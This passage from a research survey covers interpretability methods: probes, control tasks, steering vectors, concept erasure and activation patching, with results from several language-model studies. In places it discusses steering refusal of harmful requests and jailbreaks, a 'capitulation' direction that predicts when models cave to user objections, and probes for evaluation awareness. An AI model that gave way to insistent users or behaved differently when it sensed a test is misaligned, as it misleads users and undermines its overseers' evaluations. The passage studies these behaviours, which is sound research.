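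Agreement between interventions can also mislead, because two interventions that change the same mixture of properties a and b will agree simply because they are effectively the same intervention.

No experiment can remove ambiguity that comes from a disputed concept. Dong's example is race. People disagree about whether race is biological, social or both, so they also disagree about what changing someone's race would involve, even hypothetically. Belief may be similar. Suppose an intervention changes what a model asserts and how it reasons, but the model still gives in to objections just as before. Two researchers could accept every measurement and still disagree about whether the model's belief changed, because they disagree about whether believing something includes holding firm against objections. They would lose little by reporting which of the narrower properties changed and leaving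 out the word "belief".

### Different directions with the same effect

Conversely, different pushes on the network with two parts can have the same effect on answer length. Pushes of (1, 0) and (0, −1) both lengthen answers by 100 words, although one raises the probe's score and the other lowers it. Adding any multiple of (1, 1) to a push doesn't change its effect on length, so no one can tell from the longer answers alone which push caused them.

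Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general argument. For a small push of strength α along v, the change in the output is approximately

α J v,

where J is a matrix that describes how much each output responds to each entry of the activation. If there is some other vector v₀ with J v₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = J v, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Every multiple of v₀ works equally well, which makes the number of equivalent vectors infinite.

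Their experiments steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. For sentiment in Llama, two methods produced vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the results differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

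These experiments support the conclusion less strongly than the algebra does. Two steered outputs would also differ little if neither vector had much effect on the trait, which is plausible when the vectors are so different. The outputs weren't really the same, either. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector moved the next-token scores about as far as the original steering had (118 against 113 for truthfulness), and only the classifier's rating of the trait stayed similar. The algebra is limited too, because J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Testing on more varied prompts should therefore rule out some of the equivalent vectors, though perhaps not all.

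### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state exactly what their evidence can and cannot distinguish. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. Evidence on one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

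| Rung | Question about refusal | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer. | The model represents or computes refusal here. |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often it refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. |
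| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

A probe belongs on the lowest rung and steering on the middle one. Joshi and colleagues argue that most claims on the top rung go beyond their evidence, because a counterfactual requires a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. This seems too strict for counterfactuals about the activations themselves. Researchers know every step of a network's computation, so they can rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced and see what the network would have produced. But they lack a model of the property. To claim that the network would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, they must already know which change in the activations amounts to recognising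 harm. Experiments that steer harmfulness and refusal separately are attempts to identify that change.

When a steering vector reliably makes a model more honest or more likely to refuse, researchers have found what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, but they haven't yet shown that the model normally uses an internal variable for honesty to produce its answers. The vector may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. It would be a better candidate for an internal variable if it kept working on new kinds of prompts, didn't change other behaviour, and combined predictably with other interventions.

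Researchers often blur this distinction. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims, though they may not have been meant causally in some of the papers.

An estimand is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if it could be computed exactly. For a probe, it might be the best accuracy any linear classifier could achieve when predicting refusal from a layer's activations. For steering, it might be the average change in the refusal rate from adding v at a given strength. Neither quantity establishes whether the model has a variable for refusal, so that question needs a separate estimand.

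An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. In the network with two parts, steering only along (1, 1) can't distinguish the hypothesis that the length ignores a and b from the hypothesis that it depends on a − b, so both are in the same class. Steering along (1, 0) can distinguish them. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and different values for different classes. Measuring it shows which class contains the correct hypothesis, but not which hypothesis that is. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. A magnet can show which one it is, but looking at the filings and weighing them can't.

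The prompts limit what can be identified as much as the interventions do. If every test prompt in a dataset is both checked and fictional, no analysis of that dataset can separate these two properties. Researchers would have to write prompts in which a real request is checked or a fictional one isn't.

### Harding's criteria and a hard case

Harding gives a test for each of three criteria for representation: information, use and misrepresentation. Activations carry information about a property if some probe can use them to predict the property well enough on new inputs.

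To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher changes an activation so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while probes for all other properties give nearly the same results. If the network's output then gets worse, it was using the information. The change has to affect every plausible probe because nobody knows how the later layers read the information, and each probe represents one way they might. Real interventions only approximate this ideal, so researchers measure their completeness (how fully they change the target property) and selectivity (how little they change others).

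Harding uses the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us" to show why the other properties matter. Suppose that removing information about singular and plural makes BERT equally likely to fill the gap with "waves" or "wave", as predicted. If the intervention also scrambled the information about which word is the subject, we can't conclude anything about number from the successful prediction.

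A researcher can test for misrepresentation by moving the activation for a particular input towards the correct label. If the output improves, the activation had misrepresented the property. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, pushing the activation towards "noun" should make BERT rate the sentence as more acceptable.

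The criteria are harder to apply to the directions in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, which predict whether a model will abandon its answer when a user objects. Whether they carry information depends on the threshold. The direction that scored 0.632 did significantly better than chance but was below the study's minimum for a usable probe, and the one that scored 0.710 was just above it. Harding accepts that representation comes in degrees and that the threshold should depend on what one wants to explain.

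The test for use is harder to apply. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 made the model abandon its answers less often. If those answers were right, removal improved the output, but passing the test requires the output to get worse. The direction passes only if the researcher defines the task as deferring to the user. The two directions whose removal had no effect don't clearly fail, because the same information may have remained available along other directions.

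Misrepresentation is the hardest of the three to apply. "Waltzes" is a noun in that sentence however BERT processes it, but the label for a capitulation direction is the model's own later behaviour. If an activation predicts that the model will give way and the model stands firm, the activation isn't wrong about the input. It could be wrong about the input only if the direction represented something about the conversation. When a mistaken user insists, for example, the same activation would be an error if the direction represents that the user is probably right, but accurate if it represents that the user is insistent.

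Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, following Jerry Fodor. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation must explain how a state can have a definite content when it also occurs in error. Otherwise, every apparent error could be a correct report of some broader property. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that errors appear only once one assumes something about what is useful to the system or which formats it can read. For example, a response to a face-like object misrepresents it as a face only if the system is supposed to detect faces rather than anything face-like.

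Some philosophers would drop the misrepresentation criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, and that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers misrepresentation redundant for belief, and proposes accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity instead. Keeping the criterion seems better for a poorly defined property, because researchers who ask what would count as an error have to say what a direction is supposed to represent, and can then design an experiment to test it. Here they could compare users who are right but mild with users who are wrong but insistent, and see which group activates the direction more.

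### When success in practice is enough

Many interventions work without this kind of identification. Steering vectors induce refusal, and Venkatesh and Kurapath say the "limitation is representational, not functional" in their own result. Someone who just wants longer answers can use (1, 0) or (0, −1) without knowing what either represents. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly recommends measuring progress by results on proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues agree that some tasks need less identification than others. To classify inputs, it is enough to know the activations up to any transformation that keeps the classes linearly separable. Steering may need only the right group of dimensions for a concept, while editing one piece of a model's knowledge requires identifying the individual element.

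One objection is that success on a proxy task supports a wider claim only if it rules out internal explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure at the real goal. Examples include edits to models that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors that don't work as intended on unfamiliar prompts. Suppose that on some new kind of prompt, the length of the network's answers depends on a alone. Pushing by (1, 0) still adds 100 words, but pushing by (0, −1) now adds none, and the researcher could not have predicted which push would fail by testing answer length on the original prompts. Identification would not have prevented the failure, but the researcher would have known which assumption to check.

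A pragmatist can reply that the researcher could have tested both interventions on more kinds of prompts. Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive testing partly solves the problem, and that nobody has yet shown their framework predicts failures before they happen.

Practical success is probably enough when the aim is control and the intervention will be used on inputs similar to those tested. Dong defends coarse variables on similar grounds, because they are easy to measure and can be reliable as long as the mix of their parts stays steady. For example, biodiversity may count as a cause of stability among ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways, but not among ecosystems in general.

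Successful steering isn't enough to identify a property, because hypotheses that disagree about what the property is can all predict the same success. Prompts on which a steering vector unexpectedly stops working are more useful than further prompts on which it works, because they can rule out some of these hypotheses.

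## Decoding experiments and what a probe measures

In a decoding experiment, researchers train a probe and report how well it predicts a label on new inputs. In 2016 Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points in a network at once. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead compares them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

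### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to give every word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For a control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels and used that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

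| Probe | Activations | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer memorised the random labels almost perfectly, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Probes are slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, and hardly more accurate than on an untrained layer. These accuracies may not show how well each layer represents parts of speech, because probes can probably identify individual words more easily in the first layer and the untrained one, and a word's identity is a good clue to its part of speech.

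Control tasks of this kind detect only one shortcut, memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, so the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation. Researchers who suspect a different shortcut have to design a different control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead it to the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.284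 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

Shuffling all the labels is simpler but rules out less. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used pairs of short texts to build probes for four concepts, including ambition and envy. Their controls included training on random labels and shrinking the probes, and the probes stayed accurate with fewer than 80 parameters. These controls make it unlikely that the distinction comes from the probe rather than the network, but they don't show that the probe detects ambition. In one pair, the ambitious speaker wants a million followers this year, and the other speaker mentions no number or deadline. A probe that detected numbers and deadlines could pass both controls.

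Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case. They probed Qwen3-14B for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is inference to the best explanation) and reached 100% accuracy, but each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed information about the benchmark, the number of answer options and response length. They conclude that format entirely explains the separation. That is too strong, because removing information about the benchmark necessarily removed information about the kind of reasoning too. To separate the two, researchers would need a benchmark that contains more than one kind of reasoning.

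### Decoding and use

A probe that passes every control doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues tested for this in 2021. They removed a probe's direction and measured how much the model's performance changed.

The capitulation directions discussed earlier are one example of directions that a probe can read but a model seems not to use. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found another in Qwen3 14B, where probes recovered the broader category of a concept reasonably well, but the same directions only weakly controlled which words the model predicted. A higher probe AUROC also does not necessarily mean that steering will work better. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought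 Faithfulness* (2026) compared AUROC with steering performance for four kinds of hint, using probes that predicted whether a model would acknowledge the hint in its reasoning. It found no relationship in any of the models, although four kinds of hint are too few to rule out a moderate one.

Millière describes a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information the model could use. The bound applies only to information that the chosen kind of probe can extract. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model could choose correctly between two actions, but a probe predicted an intermediate step of the problem no better than simple baselines. A follow-up experiment showed that the setup had made the probe insensitive to the identity of the labels, so its failure was not evidence that the model lacked the information.

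### A perfect score for a mixture of two properties

Suppose a network's activations for restaurant reviews consist of two numbers, (T, N). T is 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and N is defined the same way for the food. Researchers want a probe for opinions of the service. N is then a nuisance attribute, a property other than the target that may be correlated with it in the data. Half the training reviews praise the service, and N equals T in 90% of all training reviews.

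The average activation is (1, 0.9) for reviews that praise the service and (0, 0.1) for the rest. The difference between the means is therefore (1, 0.8), and the score is T + 0.8N.

| Service | Food | Share of training reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 45% | 1.8 |
| good | bad | 5% | 1.0 |
| bad | good | 5% | 0.8 |
| bad | bad | 45% | 0 |

Every review that praises the service scores at least 1.0 and every other review scores at most 0.8, so the AUROC is 1. A score equal to T alone would also have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting only the food part of a review changes this score by 0.8, while rewriting only the service part changes it by 1. The ratio of these changes, 0.8, is the probe's nuisance sensitivity. Steering along the probe's direction would change the network's representation of both the food and the service.

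In this example the sensitivity comes entirely from the choice of training reviews, because the network represents the two opinions separately. If N agrees with T in a fraction p of the reviews, the difference of the means is (1, 2p − 1), which is (1, 0.4) at 70% agreement and (1, 0) at 50%.

Real activations are noisy, and noise would make the problem slightly easier to detect. The two kinds of review in which service and food conflict differ by only 0.2 in score, so a little noise would often put them in the wrong order. But only 1% of the pairs AUROC compares contain two conflicting reviews (10% of the positives times 10% of the negatives), so getting all of those pairs wrong would lower a probe's AUROC by just 0.01. Computing the AUROC separately on conflicting cases would reveal the errors.

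### Klein's comparison of equally accurate probes

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, generalizes this example and tests whether probes on real models behave the same way. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four combinations of target and nuisance. For each combination, Klein built training sets in which the nuisance agreed with the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of cases. Klein then trained 70 probes, ten at each of seven layers, including the mean difference and several logistic probes.

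Measuring nuisance sensitivity requires pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance. For restaurant reviews, crowd workers had already written such pairs. For biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped the subject's pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. For Amazon product reviews, the model added or removed either a negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or a reference to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend"). Two language models then judged each pair, and Klein kept the pairs that both accepted. The share kept ranged from 41% for restaurant reviews to 93% for biographies.

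Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score across these pairs, divided by the average difference in score between the two target classes. A change is positive if it goes in the direction the training correlation predicts. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved the score by only 0.01–0.06 of the difference between the classes.

The next table gives results for training sets with 90% agreement. It covers only probes about as accurate as the best one, meaning the 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lay within 0.01 of zero.

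| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Nuisance sensitivity, Qwen | Nuisance sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 (9 probes) | 0.25–0.63 (8 probes) |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 (65 probes) | 0.11–0.33 (61 probes) |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 (45 probes) | 0.02–0.11 (60 probes) |
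| Negative product review | First person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 (27 probes) | 0.06–0.25 (49 probes) |

Rewriting only the food part of a review moved the "service" score of all nine restaurant probes on Qwen more than halfway to the other class. The probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC scored only 0.44–0.69 on conflicting reviews, and the lowest score was worse than chance. The biography probes were nearly perfect by the usual standard, but one could be more than four times as sensitive to gender as another.

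A higher AUROC did not reliably indicate lower nuisance sensitivity. Among Gemma probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between the two was −0.61 for restaurant reviews and +0.38 for biographies. Checking that the score responds to the target doesn't identify the less sensitive probes either. When an edit changed the service but not the food, the score of every near-best restaurant probe moved by 0.84–1.19 times the difference between the classes, regardless of how much the food affected it.

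Most of the effect came from the training data. With 50% agreement, the sensitivity of near-best probes stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both sets of product reviews. The product reviews also test whether associations in ordinary text matter more than those in the training set. Negations appear in 64% of ordinary negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, whereas writers refer to themselves about equally often in both. With 90% agreement in training, the median sensitivity was 0.05–0.06 for negation and 0.12–0.17 for the first person, although negation should have had the larger effect if ordinary associations were the main cause.

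Restaurant reviews were a partial exception, since near-best probes on Qwen had sensitivities of 0.02–0.28 even with 50% agreement. The directions for service and food overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.65–0.83, so praise for the food also moves the activation along the service direction. This overlap affects the mean difference much more than it affects logistic probes. Balanced training data can't remove the overlap from the model, which may partly represent both opinions as general satisfaction with the meal.

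Klein also compared two ways of choosing among probes. The usual way is to keep the probe with the highest AUROC on a separate development set. The other is to keep the probe with the highest AUROC on conflicting cases, which requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. On Qwen, choosing by conflicting cases lowered average sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 for restaurant reviews, from 0.22 to 0.13 for biographies and from 0.17 to 0.11 for the first person, while overall AUROC fell by at most 0.012. Sensitivity to negation stayed at 0.04, which left little room for improvement. When Klein added probes trained after projecting out nuisance directions to the candidates, the first three figures fell further, to 0.34, 0.03 and 0.07.

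The results have several limits. Klein examined one named nuisance at a time, so a probe that ignores the food may still respond to politeness or length. Both models are mid-sized and all the probes are linear. Language models judged the edits, and the two judges agreed only poorly to moderately. Two other models judged that 12–22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or were broken text. The restaurant edits are more trustworthy, because people wrote them and other people labelled the results, but only 86 of those pairs passed the judging. The ranking of probes by sensitivity hardly changed when Klein used looser filters.

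The 90% agreement is realistic for at least one of the settings. In the original collection of biographies, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women, so a researcher who trained an occupation probe on the unadjusted collection would get a correlation of about this size. The correlation is artificial for the first person.

Klein ran a further test on toxic comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance, but left it out of the main results because the judges rejected most of the edits. With 90% agreement, the most accurate toxicity probes usually ranked harmless comments that mentioned these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither, a finding that doesn't depend on the edits.

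### Logical validity behind a constant answer

Klein measured what a score tracks in the text, which leaves open how a decodable property relates to the model's answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half each differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a logistic probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on arguments whose logical structure did not appear in the probe's training set.

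A false conclusion may look odd whatever the premises are, so a probe for validity can pick up plausibility instead. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817 overall and 0.933 on conclusions with an added negation. It scored only 0.592 when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, compared with 0.915 when the premises were present. The original probe therefore measured a mixture of validity and plausibility, in proportions that depended on how the conclusion was wrong.

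They also designed a task in which plausibility could not help. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model has to classify a stated final position as correct or incorrect. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other paths, and a probe given only the stated position scored 0.500. With two or three moves, a probe on the model's activations reached 0.704. With four to six, it reached only 0.581, which suggests the method doesn't find an answer when the model can't compute one.

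The model answered YES every time, but its output still contained information about validity. It scored YES above NO for every conclusion, usually by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid. Without any probe, this margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Fitting a new cut-off for the margin raised accuracy to 81.0%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt instead raised it to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the scores back towards the original cut-off.

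Most of what the probe detected was also available from the model's output scores, so it would be misleading to describe it as knowledge that the model had but did not express. The probe's advantage over the output scores fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to about 0.01 in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models can still show similar gaps between their answers and their activations. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes could decode the correct answer to some short logical problems from a 9-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of up to 1.00, even though the model answered "yes" nearly every time.

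### What to report before naming a score

A decoding study should report how well someone could predict the same property without access to the activations, because chance is often too low a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates a baseline from wording alone. For well-known probes that separate true from false statements, this baseline was close to chance on most datasets, so vocabulary is unlikely to explain their success. Other probes do badly against baselines of this kind. In *Before the Choice*, seven features of the text together with the model's choice gave an accuracy of 0.195, compared with 0.020 for the probe. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The comparison should also include the model's output scores where they are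 available.

The report should also explain how the researchers chose and tested the probe. Picking the layer that does best on the test set inflates the score. Villuri and colleagues avoided this by using only the training arguments to choose the layer. Splitting similar inputs between training and test sets also inflates the score, so *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) held out all conversations about the same question together. It also repeated the whole procedure 20 times with shuffled labels to measure the scores that meaningless labels produce.

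For each plausible nuisance variable, readers need to know how often it agrees with the target in the training data and how well the probe ranks cases where the two conflict. If researchers can edit the nuisance variable alone, they should report how much the probe's score changes and compare that with the change from placebo edits. Klein considers passing such tests necessary but not sufficient for naming a score after a property.

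A study that also intervenes along the probe's direction should report a control for the intervention. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied models that followed a hint naming a wrong answer, and looked for a direction that represented the hint while the models explained their choice. In one model, the direction recovered the hint almost perfectly, and intervening along it had a larger effect than intervening along a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of that effect, so only the remainder could be evidence about the hint.

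Researchers may disagree about whether noticing that someone will check the answer is part of evaluation awareness or a nuisance variable. When the boundaries of a property are disputed like this, a narrow name such as "score for prompts framed as tests" describes the measurement better than "evaluation awareness" does.

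## Interventions tested where the right answer is known

Researchers can test an intervention method on grammatical number, where they know what a correct change looks like. They can't do this for belief while they disagree about what belief is. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the subject is singular, so the verb should be "locks". An intervention that makes the model treat the subject as plural should change the verb to "lock" without affecting how the model represents the number of "keys". A method that fails this test is unlikely to be trustworthy for belief, and one that passes might still fail for belief, which may have several parts or not lie along a direction at all.

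Interventions can also be tested on other properties, such as the language a model is writing in, which anyone can see. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) used an inference task in which explicit rules connect a few intermediate features of the sentences to the correct label, so the researchers knew which features a model should need.

### Erasing a property

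After researchers project out one probe's direction, a new probe can often still read the property along another direction. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), researchers therefore train a linear probe, project out its direction, train another probe on what remains, and continue for a chosen number of rounds. Each round also removes any other information that lies along the same direction.

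*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a single formula. The method, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure, gives the two classes the same average activation. No linear probe can then predict the label with a lower expected loss than a probe that ignores the activation. If the label of each input is available, the formula is

h′ = h − (z − p) d,

where z is 1 for a plural and 0 for a singular, p is the share of plurals, and d is the difference of the class means. In the worked example from the start of this report, p is 0.5 and d is (4, 3), so the method subtracts (2, 1.5) from each plural and adds it to each singular.

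| Opening | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs | (4, 5) | (2, 3.5) |
| The cars | (6, 3) | (4, 1.5) |
| The dog | (1, 2) | (3, 3.5) |
| The car | (1, 0) | (3, 1.5) |

Both classes now average (3, 2.5), and no straight line separates them. But the first number is 3 for both singulars and 2 or 4 for the plurals, so a nonlinear probe, and perhaps the network's later layers, could still distinguish them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative as measured by AUROC. If three plurals scored 2, 2 and 5 and three singulars all scored 3, the averages would be equal, but the singular would score higher in two thirds of the singular-plural pairs.

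For new inputs without labels, LEACE has to estimate how far each activation leans towards plural. With a two-valued property, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·d)] d, where w = Σ⁻¹d.

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together. The method measures the property along w and moves the activation along d. Among all erasers made of a linear map and a constant shift, it changes the activations least in average squared distance.

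Erasure tests whether a model needs some information. Rozanova and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which they call mnestic probing. They erased everything except the directions their probes had selected, to see whether those directions were enough for the task.

### Replacing a value

Researchers can also switch the subject's number from singular to plural instead of removing it. AlterRep uses the same series of probes as INLP, but pushes the activation to the other side of each probe's boundary. Hao and Linzen's strongest interventions on BERT worked in much the same way. Gradient-based methods use a probe with a hidden layer and adjust the entries of the activation, within a fixed limit, until the probe classifies it as plural.

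Activation patching needs no probe, because it takes the replacement from another run of the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the steps for a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation at some location.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activation at that location with the saved one.
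3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the location probably matters for recalling where the landmark is.

### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared erasure with replacement in BERT, using sentences from Wikipedia. The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject and were supposed to leave unchanged the number of the noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in the example above. The researchers trained separate validation probes to read both properties before and after each intervention. These probes never saw the data used to build the interventions, and the two properties were uncorrelated in the probes' training data.

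Completeness measures how fully the target changed. For replacement, it is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value. For erasure, the probe should be undecided, so a probability of 0.5 counts as complete and 0 or 1 as a total failure. Selectivity is 1 if the probe for the other noun gives the same probabilities as before, and 0 if they shift as much as possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

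R = 2CS / (C + S).

A completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 give a reliability of 0.45, well below their ordinary average of 0.6. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0.

The table shows each method's best result in BERT's final layer. RLACE, another erasure method, searches for the smallest set of directions to remove. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are gradient-based.

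| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Replacement was more reliable than erasure here and in nearly every other layer. AlterRep and INLP used the same probes, so the difference comes from what each method does with the directions. AlterRep also had the largest effect on behaviour. BERT originally chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, and most settings of AlterRep lowered this almost to zero. However, no method was reliable in every layer. The gradient-based methods did best in layers 1–9 and AlterRep did best in the last three, which suggests that BERT represents grammatical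 number less linearly in its earlier layers.

Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because no English sentence has a subject without a number. "Boy" can become "boys", but nothing corresponds to "boy" with its number removed, so erasure produces activations unlike any that BERT or the validation probes have received. The details of the projection may matter too, since a score of 0 in the worked example looked very singular rather than neutral. LEACE moves activations to the average instead of to 0 and might do better, but Canby and colleagues did not test it.

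Reliability also depends on the model. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to the very small Pythia-70M. On the Wikipedia sentences, AlterRep was more reliable than FGSM in Llama (0.77 against 0.42) but less reliable in Pythia (0.49 against 0.61). The paper's own method, which doesn't use a probe, scored 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia. It calculates which change to the activation would most raise the score of "are" relative to "is". That makes it good for control but poor for finding out whether a model uses number, since an intervention designed to change the verb will change it whether or not the model uses number.

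Replacement also requires an opposite value. The opposite is obvious for grammatical number, but for evaluation awareness it could be a belief that the conversation is real, a belief that nobody is testing the model, or no belief either way. Researchers who choose one of these are already partly defining evaluation awareness.

### Reading directions and steering directions

Measured at equal side effects, the best direction for reading truthfulness was a poor one for steering, as Sadeghi and Becker found. Their graded series of directions has the formula

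w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ d,

where Σ_W is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best linear classifier, and a very large one gives the mean difference d.

The best direction for reading a property from activations can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose an activation is (t + n, n), where t is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and n increases with the length of the text. If true and false statements have the same average length, the mean difference between their activations is (1, 0). This direction detects truth badly because length dominates the first number. Subtracting the second number from the first recovers t exactly, so the best reading direction is (1, −1). But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, as if the text had become shorter, when changing t should leave n the same. LEACE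 avoids this problem by reading along (1, −1) and moving activations along (1, 0).

The separation between reading and steering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Some intermediate directions steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for reading and steering.

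Another direction sometimes steers a model better than the mean difference. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found the main axes along which activations vary and chose the one that best separated two languages. With changes of equal size, steering Qwen 3.5-2B along this axis switched its output from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the mean difference. For Chinese to English, the figures were 47.5% and 25.2%. A researcher who wants to both read and change a property should therefore test directions separately for each use.

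### Effects along directions the network doesn't use

Researchers can also patch along a single direction v of length 1. They give the activation in run B the same position along v as the activation in run A, and leave the rest unchanged:

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction v so that this patch produces the answer that run A would have given. Makelov and colleagues warn that such a patch can succeed even if the network never uses v.

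The paper's simplest example is a network with three hidden numbers. The network sets the first and third equal to its input x and the second to 0, then adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third number. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5.

| Patch | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
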